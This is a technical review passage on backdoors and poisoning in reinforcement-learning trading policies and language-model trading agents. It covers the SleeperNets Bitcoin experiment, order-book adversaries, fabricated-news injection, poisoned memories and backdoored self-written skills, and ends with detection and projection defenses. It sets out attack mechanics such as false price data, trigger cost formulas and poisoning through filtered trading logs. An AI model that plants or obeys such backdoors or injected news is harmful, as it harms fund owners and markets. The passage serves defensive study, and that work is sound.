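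*Sleeper Agents* fits less well because its reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, yet the backdoors persisted. Writing insecure code and responding to a special marker are further from what safety training usually covers than openly complying with a harmful request, so less of the training may have carried over. The replications suggest that how the backdoor was planted also matters, since two Llama models of the same size could respond differently to the same clean training.

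In Zhan and colleagues' tests, clean SFT erased most of the backdoors even though the triggered behaviour never came up, so the absence of a trigger does not reliably protect a backdoor. In a few tests, GRPO seemed to strengthen what was left. The gradient formula allows both outcomes, because any update to shared weights can strengthen or weaken the triggered behaviour. SFT may have moved the weights further than the short GRPO runs that followed. If so, much longer reinforcement learning could also weaken a backdoor, even if it never samples the triggered behaviour.

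The planted brand recommendation earned no reward itself, but it appeared in the same answers as the correct results, which did. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a behaviour that merely accompanies success, and a developer who checks only what the reward function rewards would overlook it.

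## Backdoors in reinforcement-learning trading policies

Few backdoor experiments involve trading, although papers often mention it as a possible target. *BACKDOORL* (2021), in which an opponent's actions trigger the backdoor, lists trading systems among those at risk, but it attacks agents that compete directly with one another. *SleeperNets* did poison a Bitcoin trading policy, though in a very simple simulator.

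### The Bitcoin experiment

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets, which adjusts its altered rewards to cancel later rewards, with two fixed-reward attacks, TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M. Each attack could poison at most 0.005 percent of the observations, or one in 20,000. The researchers tried rewards of 0.05 and 0.1 for going fully short. Because the simulator measures reward as the change in the logarithm of wealth, a reward of 0.1 equals the reward for a 10.5 percent gain in a day.

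| Attack | Success | Standard deviation | Return without the trigger | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 100% | 0% | 100% | 18.5% |
| TrojDRL-W | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 13.4% |
| BadRL-M | 38.8% | 41.8% | 100% | 11.5% |

Each average covers three training runs, and the researchers capped returns at 100 percent of a clean agent's. They found no average loss for any of the attacks, but they measured returns during training, on the price history the agents were learning from. The table therefore doesn't show how the poisoned agents would have done on later prices.

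Pausing the SleeperNets attack at times lowered its poisoning rate to 0.0006 percent. If the price history covers about 1,500 days, that is one poisoned day in about every 111 passes through the data.

The attack didn't work every time. The researchers tried six combinations of the reward and the weight $\alpha$, which sets how much of the later reward the attacker subtracts. In five of them, the average success rate was at least 99.9 percent. In the sixth, the average was 66.7 percent with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is what two runs at 100 percent and one at 0 percent would produce. The failure was probably due to chance, since all three runs succeeded with the same reward and either a higher or a lower $\alpha$, but a real attacker may get only one run.

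### Why the task was easy to poison

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that most attacks succeeded because the agent risked only one day's price change each time. The simulator's design supports this explanation, since the Gym Trading Env documentation describes no order book and no effect of the agent's orders on the price.

With the default fees and borrowing costs of zero, today's position has no effect on what the agent can earn from tomorrow onward. The next state has the same value $V$ whatever the agent does. If the attacker pays $c$ for going short and $-c$ for anything else, the difference in a triggered state is

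$$Q(\text{short}) - Q(\text{other}) = (c + \gamma V) - (-c + \gamma V) = 2c.$$

Future rewards cancel out even if the attacker does nothing to cancel them. This probably explains why TrojDRL-W did almost as well as SleeperNets, and why SleeperNets still succeeded 99.9 to 100 percent of the time with $\alpha$ set to 0.

Realistic fees would make little difference. An example in Gym Trading Env's *rl tutorial* sets the fee at 0.01 percent. An agent that switches from fully long to fully short and back trades four times the value of its portfolio, which costs about 0.04 percent of that value, or 0.0004. The gap of 0.2 between the two fixed rewards is 500 times as large.

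Fixed rewards can also disrupt an agent's ordinary behaviour by making it linger where it might collect them. This agent can't do that, because the days arrive in a fixed order and no trade brings a marked day sooner or more often. This is consistent with the table, which shows no average loss.

A large fund's trading policy would be harder to poison with fixed rewards. The fund's orders move the price and it may need days to reverse a position, so the policy's future rewards depend on today's trades.

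The damage from one triggered day is also small. If Bitcoin doubles in a year, it rises by an average of 0.19 percent a day. An agent that goes short on a random day therefore ends it, on average, about 0.4 percent behind one that stays fully long. An attacker who wanted to hurt the owner would have to keep the trigger on for weeks or know when a jump was coming. An attacker could instead profit by selling just before the agent does and buying back after the agent has pushed the price down. The agent can't push the price down in this simulator, so the experiment couldn't test that attack, even though profit may be the most likely motive.

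### A financial attack tested on speech

*Trading Devil RL* (Mengara, 2024) presents a backdoor attack on financial systems that use language models and reinforcement learning, and reports a 100 percent success rate. The experiments used speech recordings from TIMIT, a collection in which 630 people each read ten sentences aloud. Mengara tested the attack on seven pretrained speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper, and it succeeded if a model gave a poisoned recording the label the attacker had chosen.

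All seven models did so every time. On clean recordings they were right 94.7 to 99.1 percent of the time, but the results table omits the accuracy of the same models without poisoning, so it is unclear how much the attack reduced accuracy.

Finance appears only in the method for generating triggers, which combines models of interest rates, share prices and the sale of large holdings with the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. In the reported results, no agent takes a position or earns a return. Reinforcement learning also plays little part. As printed, the algorithm takes random actions and updates a table of action values, but the table does not affect the trigger, which is returned with the same settings that the user entered at the start.

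The January 2025 version of the paper only suggests a possible way to detect the attack. A version from April 2025 develops the idea. It gives each input a score and flags inputs whose score is far from the average. With inputs $x$ and weights $w$, the score is

$$V(x) = \sum xw + 0.6\sum x^2 + 0.01\sum |x|^3.$$

Mengara presents this score as a Lyapunov function, a tool for proving that a system is stable, which must be positive for every nonzero input. The argument drops the first term, which is valid only if that term isn't negative. With a single input of 0.1 and a weight of −1, the score is −0.094, so it fails the requirement. The score could still work as a test for unusual inputs, depending on how many poisoned inputs it catches and how many clean ones it flags. For the full results, the paper refers readers to the code of an open-source security toolbox. This version of the paper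 still describes its experiments as using audio data, so it adds no evidence about trading policies.

### Misleading a finished agent by trading

Someone who can't interfere with a trading agent's training may still be able to mislead the agent by trading in the same market. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati trained an adversary to do this in ABIDES, a simulator in which many artificial traders send orders to an exchange. The exchange keeps an order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell, so one trader's orders change what the others see.

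The victim models were a basic agent, an ensemble of three learning algorithms, and an agent from an industrial partner. Their inputs were the ten best bids and ten best asks in the order book, three technical indicators, and their own cash and shares. The table gives the range of averages over three market configurations, each with 50 simulated trading days.

| Victim | Reduction in the victim's returns | Adversary's own loss | Share of the victim's loss from direct trades with the adversary |
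|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 82.9–95.4% | 13.8–20.1% | 12.1–17.9% |
| Ensemble | 73.9–75.3% | 21.5–28.5% | 14.2–15.4% |
| Industrial agent | 63.7–71.1% | 37.7–43.2% | 10.1–14.0% |

The abstract gives larger reductions, from 85.5 to 139.4 percent, but those are losses per trading step, not over the whole day.

Direct trades with the adversary explain only a small part of the victims' losses. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary causes losses mainly by making the order book unlike anything in the victim's training. Part of the loss could also come from price changes that reduced the value of shares the victim already held, without affecting its decisions.

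The paper describes the attack as cheap because the adversary's percentage losses are smaller than the victim's. But the victim's loss is a share of its returns, while the adversary's appears to be a share of its starting budget, which was as large as the victim's. Suppose both start with \$1 million and the industrial agent would normally earn 1 percent in a day. A 67 percent reduction in that return would cost the agent \$6,700, while the adversary would lose about \$400,000. The agent would normally have to earn about 60 percent in a day for the losses to match.

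The victims' results are also hard to reconcile with one another. Under attack, the average reward was negative in all nine combinations of agent and market. For the basic agent and the ensemble, the reward is the change in portfolio value, so a negative average should mean a loss. Yet their returns fell by less than 100 percent on average, which means they still made a profit.

The adversary also had access to more information than an ordinary trader would. It received the victim's inputs and decisions, and its training reward depended on how far its orders shifted the probabilities in the victim's policy. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that many trading platforms make decisions public, but an outsider would still need some way to obtain those probabilities.

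Because the victims had already finished training, this attack isn't poisoning, and retraining them on clean data wouldn't remove the weakness. The experiment didn't test victims that kept learning while the adversary traded. In that case, the adversary's orders would have become part of their training data, and the attack could have become poisoning.

### Who can change what a trading agent learns

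The possibilities in this table are inferences from how trading agents are trained. Neither the Bitcoin experiment nor the ABIDES experiment tested how a trading firm's data would become poisoned.

| Who | What they can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the training machine | Observations and recorded rewards | Has to break in |
| Supplier of past prices | Prices, and through them rewards | Buyers can compare several sources |
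| Supplier of other signals | The inputs that carry those signals | Can't change prices |
| Supplier of a simulator or finished policy | Almost everything the agent learns | Buyers may inspect it or build their own |
| Another trader | The live market, and so future price data | Has to pay for trades |

In this kind of simulator, each reward follows from the prices and the agent's positions, so a firm that recalculated the rewards from trusted prices would detect an intruder's changes. A check for extreme values might miss a fixed reward of 0.1, because a very volatile day could produce a reward that large.

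A supplier of past prices can influence both the agent's observations and its rewards. The supplier could make a short position earn about 0.1 by inserting a false 10 percent fall on the following day. A fully short agent would then earn 0.095, and a fully long one would lose 0.105. If the false price lasts for one day, the data contain a fall and a rise that never happened. If the price doesn't recover, all later prices are too low. A buyer could notice either change by comparing the data with a second source.

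The supplier also has less control over the poisoning rate than an intruder does, because a false price appears every time the agent passes through the data. One poisoned day in 1,500 is a rate of 0.067 percent, more than 100 times the final rate in the Bitcoin experiment.

A supplier of other signals, such as a daily measure of investor mood, might be able to plant a backdoor without falsifying prices. The supplier knows how prices later moved in the historical data, so it could give the signal a rare value on days before a fall. The agent would learn from genuine rewards to sell when it saw that value. The signal would also improve results in tests on past data, which would make it more attractive to the buyer.

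A trial on new data should show that the signal can't predict anything, but the trial might have to be long. A value that appears on 1 percent of days would turn up only two or three times in a year of trading, and a dishonest supplier could leave it out until the trial was over.

### Making a trigger with real orders

An attacker would need access to the agent's inputs to use the Bitcoin experiment's marker in live trading. The owner could also find the marker fairly easily, because that input would never change in clean data.

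An attacker without such access would need a trigger that the agent can see in ordinary market data. Liu and colleagues showed with SCAB that an opponent's legal moves can serve as a trigger in two-player games. But a market has many other traders, who can disrupt the trigger or produce it by accident.

The cost of delivering the trigger depends on what the agent observes. If it sees only daily prices and volumes, the attacker has to change one of those figures for the whole market. If it sees the order book, a few orders may be enough. Orders cost little to place, but other traders can accept them before the attacker cancels them, and placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is illegal in many markets. For agents that read news or keep written notes, text may be a cheaper way to deliver the trigger.

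The attacker also needs a way to profit from the agent's response. Let $k$ be the cost of producing the trigger, $p$ the probability that the agent responds, $m$ the resulting price change as a fraction, and $q$ the size of the attacker's own position. The attack makes money on average only if

$$p\,q\,m > k.$$

If the trigger costs \$20,000 and the agent's sale moves the price by 0.5 percent, the attacker needs a position of more than \$4 million to profit. If the agent responds only half the time, that rises to \$8 million. These figures exclude the cost of opening and closing the position.

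Like any natural trigger, the pattern also has to be rare, and how rare depends on how often the agent observes the market. A pattern with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each observation has about a 14 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,500 independent daily records. The agents in ABIDES collected data every 20 milliseconds, or 1.17 million times in a trading day. At that rate, the same pattern would appear about 117 times a day, although many appearances would be clustered because the order book changes little between observations.

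### Live markets, retraining and position limits

An agent that learns from live trading gets its rewards from the market. To teach the agent to sell after a certain pattern, a trader would need the price to fall repeatedly after that pattern, and would have to pay to push the price down whenever it didn't fall by itself.

The same feedback can weaken an existing backdoor. If the trigger makes the agent go short and the price then rises, the agent loses money. If it is still learning, it becomes less likely to respond to the trigger in the same way again.

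Changing market conditions make a backdoor's effect harder to predict. The Bitcoin agents were trained on the marker only alongside prices from 2020 to 2024. If Bitcoin later traded at twice its highest price in that period, the network would receive a combination of prices and marker that was absent from its training. The backdoor might still work, but SleeperNets was unreliable when Huang and colleagues moved poisoned policies from a simulator to a real robot. Clean policies can also fail in new conditions, so an owner could easily blame a triggered loss on a strategy that no longer suits the market.

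Training a new network from scratch on trusted data removes a backdoor that an intruder planted by poisoning one training run, but if the poison is in purchased data, every new run that uses the data can plant the backdoor again. A firm that always trains on the latest 1,000 trading days would keep a poisoned day in its data for about four years. Continuing to train the old network on clean data may not remove the backdoor, since the experiments on language models gave mixed results.

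Position limits reduce the losses a backdoor can cause, even if nobody knows about it, as long as a program separate from the policy enforces the limits. If the price rises 5 percent in a day, a fully short portfolio loses 5 percent, while one limited to shorting a fifth of its value loses at most 1 percent. A ban on short positions would block the target action in the Bitcoin experiment.

An attacker who knows a fund's trading limits can choose a target action within them, such as selling everything the fund owns. Limits at individual firms also don't stop many firms from selling at once, which could happen if they all used the same poisoned policy. A simulator with one agent and fixed prices can't show how much this would affect the market.

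### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

A backtest simulates how a policy would have traded on past data. If the data does not contain the trigger, the backtest can reveal a backdoor only through lower returns, and trading returns are so noisy that even a large drop may go unnoticed.

In the Bitcoin experiment, the standard deviation of the poisoned agents' returns was 18.5 percent of a clean agent's return. Suppose that this is the variation between training runs and that clean agents vary equally. To compare the averages of two groups, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

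$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 18.5^2}{5^2} \approx 215,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ the loss to be detected, here 5 percent. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. They give a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss.

Rathbun and colleagues used three runs. By the same formula, three runs per group have only about a 6 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent loss, barely more than the false-alarm rate. The loss would have to be at least 42 percent for the chance of detection to reach 80 percent. The absence of a measured loss is therefore weak evidence against a small reduction in returns.

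The figure of 215 is a rough estimate. If the clean agents' returns varied by only 11.5 percent, as they did under BadRL-M, about 149 runs per group would be enough. Three runs are also too few to measure the variation well. If returns follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 18.5 percent is compatible with a true value from about 10 to 116 percent. Even at the lower end, the test would need about 60 runs per group.

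A firm that buys a finished policy is in a worse position because it has only one suspect policy to test. It could train many clean policies for comparison, but with a standard deviation of 18.5 percent, the purchased policy would have to earn about 36 percent less than their average for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeating the backtest wouldn't help if the policy and the simulator are deterministic.

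More runs can't solve the problem if the backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary returns at all, as in the ideal case in the theory behind SleeperNets. Such a policy would pass a backtest of any length, as long as the trigger never appeared in the data.

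## Language-model trading agents and the text they read

An outsider has few ways to deliver a trigger to a trading policy that takes only numbers as input. A language model can also read news, company filings and notes about its own past trades, so anyone who can publish text may be able to influence it.

A developer turns a language model into a trading agent by writing a program around it. Before each decision, the program puts prices, news and the state of the account into a prompt. The model answers in a fixed format, such as buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. The program sends the order to a broker, records the result and includes part of that record in later prompts.

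Much of the text that trading agents read comes from public sources. *INVESTORBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for these agents, takes market data from Yahoo Finance and filings from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's archive. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), the benchmark's news comes from public datasets and the commercial supplier Refinitiv. Such agents already trade real money. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the broker Robinhood now lets customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts.

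### A language model trained on trading rewards

Many of these agents use a general-purpose model not trained to trade. In *FLAG-TRADER*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model with PPO, the algorithm used to train the poisoned Bitcoin agent. *Towards Smarter Trading* (2026), a master's thesis, describes another language model trained to trade by reinforcement learning.

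FLAG-Trader uses SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Xiong and colleagues froze its lower layers and trained the upper ones together with two added networks. One network outputs the probabilities of selling everything, holding, and buying with all available cash. The other estimates the value of the current state, which PPO requires. The agent earned more than a buy-and-hold investor on all six assets tested.

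The printed prompt contains past prices, the account's cash and holdings, and the agent's last ten rewards, account values and actions. The formal definition of the state also includes news sentiment or economic indicators, but the prompt has no field for them. The reward is the daily change in the Sharpe ratio,

$$r_t = SR_t - SR_{t-1},$$

where $SR_t$ is the average daily profit since the start, minus the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of those profits. The rewards therefore come from prices and the agent's own trades. Xiong and colleagues don't name the source of their prices.

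This reward limits how much influence a supplier of false prices can have. Suppose the average daily profit so far is 0.1, the standard deviation is 1 and the risk-free rate is zero. A false price that makes the next day's profit 1 earns a reward of 0.084 after 10 days, but only 0.009 after 100 days. A larger false profit increases the reward only up to a point, because it also raises the standard deviation. After 100 days, no single day's profit can earn a reward above about 0.042.

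An intruder who rewrites the stored rewards avoids this limit. But each reward also appears in the next ten prompts, so changing it after the episode would make the records disagree unless the intruder changed those prompts too.

A backdoor could also arrive with the pretrained model, and the frozen layers would preserve any part of it they contained. But FLAG-Trader chooses trades with a new network instead of the model's usual text output, so a backdoor that makes the model write certain words would not automatically make it sell. There appears to be no published backdoor test of FLAG-Trader or any similar system, so it is unknown how well these attacks would work.

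### False prices, false records and false holdings

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested other attacks on two kinds of language-model trading agent, using a replay of US market data from October 1 to 31 of an unstated year. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each started with \$5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks without fees. The table gives returns for the month.

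| Attack | Adaptive agent, clean → attacked | Procedural agent, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated news | 11.6% → 5.3% | Not given → 5.8% |
| Reversed instructions in the prompt | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| False trades in the agent's memory | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

False reports of current holdings had the most dramatic effect. The procedural agent kept receiving reports that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. Because the simulator allowed short selling, the agent built up a short position in a rising market and ended with \$1,929. The adaptive agent received reports that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose because the stock did, so an owner who checked only the return would have missed that the agent's largest holding grew from an average of 26 percent of the portfolio to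 44 percent.

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the server that supplied the adaptive agent with prices and social-media posts. On October 22, the false server reported that Microsoft and Apple had each lost about 60 percent of their value, and the agent spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. A day later it still wrongly counted the Apple shares among its holdings. The attack resembled a backdoor in that the server worked normally until a chosen date, but the hidden behaviour was in the server's code, not in the model.

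The effects of fabricated news are less clear. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.8 percent return as close to its clean baseline, but that baseline was about 1 percent in their other tests. *TradeTrap* also reports results for only one month and gives no measure of variation between runs, so small differences in its results mean little. It lists model backdoors among the risks to trading agents but doesn't test any.

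### An attacker who can only post

Most of the attacks in *TradeTrap* require access to the agent's tools, prompts or files. Wang and Saxena considered an attacker who can only publish false news where the agent will read it. They built a simple agent around GPT-4o-mini and tested it on 15 US stocks, in roughly 10,000 decisions. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. In 150 runs without false news, the decision never changed, so chance doesn't explain the results.

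Fabricated market information succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for text that tried to override the agent's instructions. False news works better because the agent is instructed to act on news. Two of the fabricated reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition.

Success also depended on what the agent was about to do. False technical indicators succeeded 91 percent of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, but 12 percent when it would have bought. An agent with no plan to trade has little evidence against a false signal, whereas one about to buy already has genuine indicators that support the purchase. But the comparison is between ten stocks and five others on one day, so differences between the stocks may explain part of the gap. Fabricated events, such as the loss of a senior executive, succeeded 69 percent of the time when the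 agent would have held and 100 percent when it would have bought.

In most of the experiments, Wang and Saxena put the false item at the end of the news and labeled it as adversarial. For 12 of the strongest items, they then compared this arrangement with one where the item came first, as an ordinary headline.

| Model | Openly marked | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
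| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only marked items. The label and the item's position changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a smaller test with marked items, the stronger GPT-5 changed its decision 45 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Using several agents helped when analysts reported to a single trader, where attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time, but the rate was 74 percent when the agents debated one another.

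An attacker who controls the direction of an agent's trades may still not make it lose money, because the result depends on how the market moves. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks, giving the agent \$10,000 of its own money and \$10,000 of credit. When it was repeatedly fed false good news, the agent ended with \$1,309 more on average than without the attack, because the market was rising and one stock did especially well. Repeated false bad news left it with \$309 less.

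The attacker's profit depends on how many agents react. A false item costs almost nothing to write and post, but one agent's order of about \$16,000 barely moves a large company's share price. If 10,000 such agents all responded to the same item, their orders would total about \$160 million. Wang and Saxena measured only the orders of single agents, so the effect of many agents on a market remains an estimate.

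Like the order-book attack on trading policies, the attacks in both studies act on a trained model and don't put a backdoor in its weights. A fabricated report works because of what it means, and even an unpoisoned agent might sensibly sell if the report were true. A backdoor trigger can be an otherwise meaningless input that affects only the poisoned model.

### When trading logs become training data

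A false news item can affect a trading agent's later decisions if the developer trains the agent on records of its own activity. Boisvert and colleagues, who planted a data leak in a customer-service agent, also describe an attacker who tampers with the environment while a developer collects records of an agent at work. The developer later trains the model on the poisoned records, so the attacker never needs access to the training process. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attackers can also add poisoned records to the public repositories that developers use for agent training. Some trading agents already refine their policies from experience, including the one presented in *EvolveTrade* (2026).

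How the developer uses the trading records determines whether real market results correct the poisoning. Suppose false bad news containing an unusual phrase appears on 40 days and the agent sells every time. The price falls on 18 of those days and rises by similar amounts on the other 22. Reinforcement learning on all 40 trades would slightly discourage these sales, because they lost money on average.

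A developer who instead fine-tunes the model to imitate only its profitable trades would keep the 18 successful sales and discard the 22 failures. In the remaining examples, the phrase is always followed by a sale, so the model may learn to sell whenever it sees the phrase, even in harmless news. It would then have a backdoor in its weights. The attacker does not need to move the price, because the developer's filter removes the evidence against selling.

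### Memories that outlast the news

An agent can also retain false information in its memory without any change to its weights. According to *LLMs4All*, the trading agent FinMem keeps prices, social-media sentiment and news in short-term memory, and earnings reports and economic data in longer-lasting layers whose entries fade over time. A false earnings report might therefore influence it for longer than a false headline.

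In *TradeTrap*, the attacker wrote directly to the agent's files. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could only add text to something the agent reads once. Its agents did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, not trading, and used five memory systems. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and poison refined for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9 to 46 percent of later tasks. With simpler poison, it did so in 8 to 21 percent.

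Deleting the original false entry wouldn't always stop the attack, because agents wrote new entries based on it. In 37 to 63 percent of the cases where an agent retrieved refined poison, at least some of it came from these later entries.

Ordinary entries already in memory offer some protection. In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The attack then affected 0 to 5.3 percent of later tasks, and for every memory system the share was lower than without those conversations. The false entry had to compete with many others for retrieval. A trading agent that reads hundreds of news items a day might have similar protection, unless it stores the false entry as a permanent rule or as part of its account history.

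### Backdoors in skills the agent writes for itself

Some agents learn by writing instructions for themselves. One language model performs tasks, and another turns the records into reusable written skills. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, planted backdoors in such skills by adding poisoned tasks to those the agent learned from. The attacker couldn't edit the skills or the agent's records. The attack poisons the learning process, but the backdoor is in the written skills and the model's weights don't change.

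The attacker has one of two goals. In payload injection, the trigger makes the agent add an unwanted behaviour to an answer that is still correct. In answer corruption, the trigger makes the answer wrong.

For payload injection, Lin and colleagues used 20 poisoned tasks against agents based on the model Kimi-K2.5. They tried four methods of writing skills and three collections of spreadsheet and question-answering tasks. The triggered behaviour appeared in 59 to 100 percent of cases, averaging 80 percent. Without the trigger, accuracy was on average only 1.1 points lower than after clean learning.

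They tested answer corruption on questions about tables, using one method of writing skills. Adding the trigger made the agent get 80 percent of the questions it otherwise answered correctly wrong, compared with 54 percent when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both cases, accuracy without the trigger stayed within 0.2 points of normal.

The attack is harder than it may seem from these figures. The agent has to write the malicious rule into a skill, load that skill at the right moment and follow the rule, and it can fail at any of these steps. Lin and colleagues repeatedly revised the poisoned tasks using their own copy of the learning system, and two simpler attacks succeeded only 28 and 38 percent of the time on average in the payload tests. But the attacker didn't need to know which model the victim used. Payload injection still succeeded 85 percent of the time on average when the copy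 used a different model.

Payload injection would probably transfer to trading more easily than answer corruption. In these experiments, the attacker supplied the reference answers for the poisoned tasks and could mark a wrong answer as correct, but an outsider usually can't decide whether a trade makes money. Training on profit would therefore tend to correct losing trades, but it wouldn't correct an extra behaviour that doesn't affect profit, such as sending the agent's planned orders to an outside server. If the server's replies improved the trades, training could even strengthen the behaviour, as it did with the planted server calls in question-answering models.

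### News, memory and weights compared

The table compares a false news item, a false memory and a backdoor in the weights. The entries combine results from different kinds of agent because no study has compared all three in trading.

| | False news item | False memory | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Usually while the item is in the prompt | Until it fades or someone removes every copy | Through restarts and sometimes through retraining |
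| Cost to the attacker | Almost nothing per post | A post the agent stores, or access to its files | Poisoned training data, or a poisoned model |
| Ease of discovery | Readable and open to checking against other sources | Readable, but may resemble a genuine record | No readable rule; ordinary tests may miss it |

A poisoned memory is easier to read than a network's weights, but it may still be hard to recognize as poisoned. The false trades in *TradeTrap* had real prices and plausible times. A separate program could catch them by comparing the agent's records with the broker's, but it couldn't check a false opinion or trading rule this way. Lin and colleagues found that their corrupted skills presented the malicious rule as an ordinary step in solving the task.

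Planting a backdoor in a model's weights generally takes more preparation, though not necessarily a large share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly the same across training sets of different sizes. The backdoor may also last. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* cites BadAgent, an early attack on language-model agents, which succeeded almost as often after the model was retrained on clean data, although other backdoors have been much less durable.

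Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights, but if the new model keeps the old memory and skills, it also keeps any poison in them. Clearing the memory removes any poison stored there but leaves any backdoor in the weights.

After a suspicious trade, an owner could replay the decision without the news item that preceded it. If the agent no longer makes the trade, the item affected the decision, but it could have been either persuasive false news or a backdoor trigger. To help distinguish these, the owner could give the full prompt and the same memories to a similar model from a trusted source, as a control. If that model makes the same trade, the text is probably misleading in itself.

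## Finding and disabling backdoors in policies

A backdoor can leave a policy's returns unchanged when the trigger is absent. *PolicyGuard* describes a "hard-coded" backdoor, a program that runs a clean policy until the trigger appears and then switches to a second policy that loses. Until the switch, the program makes the same decisions as the clean policy, so no number of test runs without the trigger could distinguish the two.

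A backdoor in a network's weights can come close to this. Vyas and colleagues, who planted backdoors by editing finished policies, calculated how much such an edit can change the expected return $J$ on clean inputs. There, the edited policy $\pi_b$ earns as much as the original policy $\pi$ would with the affected neurons removed. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the difference is at most

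$$\lvert J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)\rvert \le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma_f(1-\gamma)}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the policy's actions, $\delta$ is a limit on how differently the environment responds to the two policies, and $B$ measures the strength of the removed connections. With $r_{\max} = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99, $\sigma_f = 1$, $B = 0.001$ and negligible $\delta$, the returns differ by at most 0.2, while a perfect policy could earn 100. In practice, the edited policies kept 85 to 100 percent of the normal score on six Atari games, so a clean test might have raised suspicion about some of them.

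In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) ran backdoored agents without their triggers in two robot contests and three versions of a mobile-network task. Their test for abnormal failures never flagged any of these agents. Trading returns are so noisy that even a backdoor that reduces them could go unnoticed.

### Screening the training records

A firm that trains its own agent can flag recorded rewards outside the range the task can produce. This check would expose SleeperNets on Q\*bert.

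When rewards have no fixed limits, as in trading, the firm has to choose a threshold for flagging them, and some clean rewards will cross it. Suppose 0.1 percent of clean rewards do. SleeperNets poisoned 0.0006 percent of the observations in the Bitcoin experiment. At that rate, a million records would contain 6 poisoned rewards, and the check would also flag about 1,000 clean ones. The firm could tell them apart by recalculating each flagged reward from trusted prices.

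The inception attack keeps every reward within normal limits, so it passes a range check, and the Daze and SCAB attacks don't falsify rewards. A firm that buys a finished policy usually has no training records to screen.

### Projecting observations onto clean ones

Bharti and colleagues clean the policy's inputs and leave the policy unchanged. The defender needs some trigger-free runs but doesn't have to see the policy's weights or retrain it. The method relies on the numbers in an observation usually varying together, which keeps clean observations close to a lower-dimensional subspace.

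The defender calculates the average clean observation $\hat\mu$ and the $d$ directions in which clean observations vary most, which form the columns of a matrix $U_d$. During use, a program keeps only the part of each observation $s$ that lies along those directions,

$$\hat s = \hat\mu + U_d U_d^\top (s - \hat\mu),$$

and passes the result to the policy.

Suppose an agent sees the daily price changes of two shares, and the two changes are always equal. A trigger that adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second turns (2, 2) into (3, 1). Projecting (3, 1) onto the line of equal changes restores (2, 2). But if the trigger adds 1 to both numbers, the result is (3, 3), which is already on the line, so projection passes it to the policy unchanged.

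The method comes with a guarantee, which Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate as

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \epsilon.$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best policy without an attack, and $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the value of the protected policy under attack. An observation has $D$ dimensions, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations along direction $i$. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the policy's output can change with its input, and $\epsilon$ is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. The guarantee requires that the trigger lie entirely in the discarded directions and have a limited size, and that the backdoored policy match the best policy on clean inputs.

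At a discount factor of 0.99, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if $L$ times the square root is below 0.01. According to Bharti and colleagues, the number of clean interactions required for the guarantee grows in proportion to $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. At the same discount factor, $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million. The method may work with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

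Uddin and colleagues tested the projection on an agent that uses 160 measurements to control a mobile network. When they built the triggers to lie in the directions the projection discards, it fully restored the agent's return under all four attacks. They then let the triggers change the measurements freely.

| Attack | Length of the trigger's discarded part, relative to the whole trigger | Lost return recovered |
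|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Inception | 45.2% | 0.1% |
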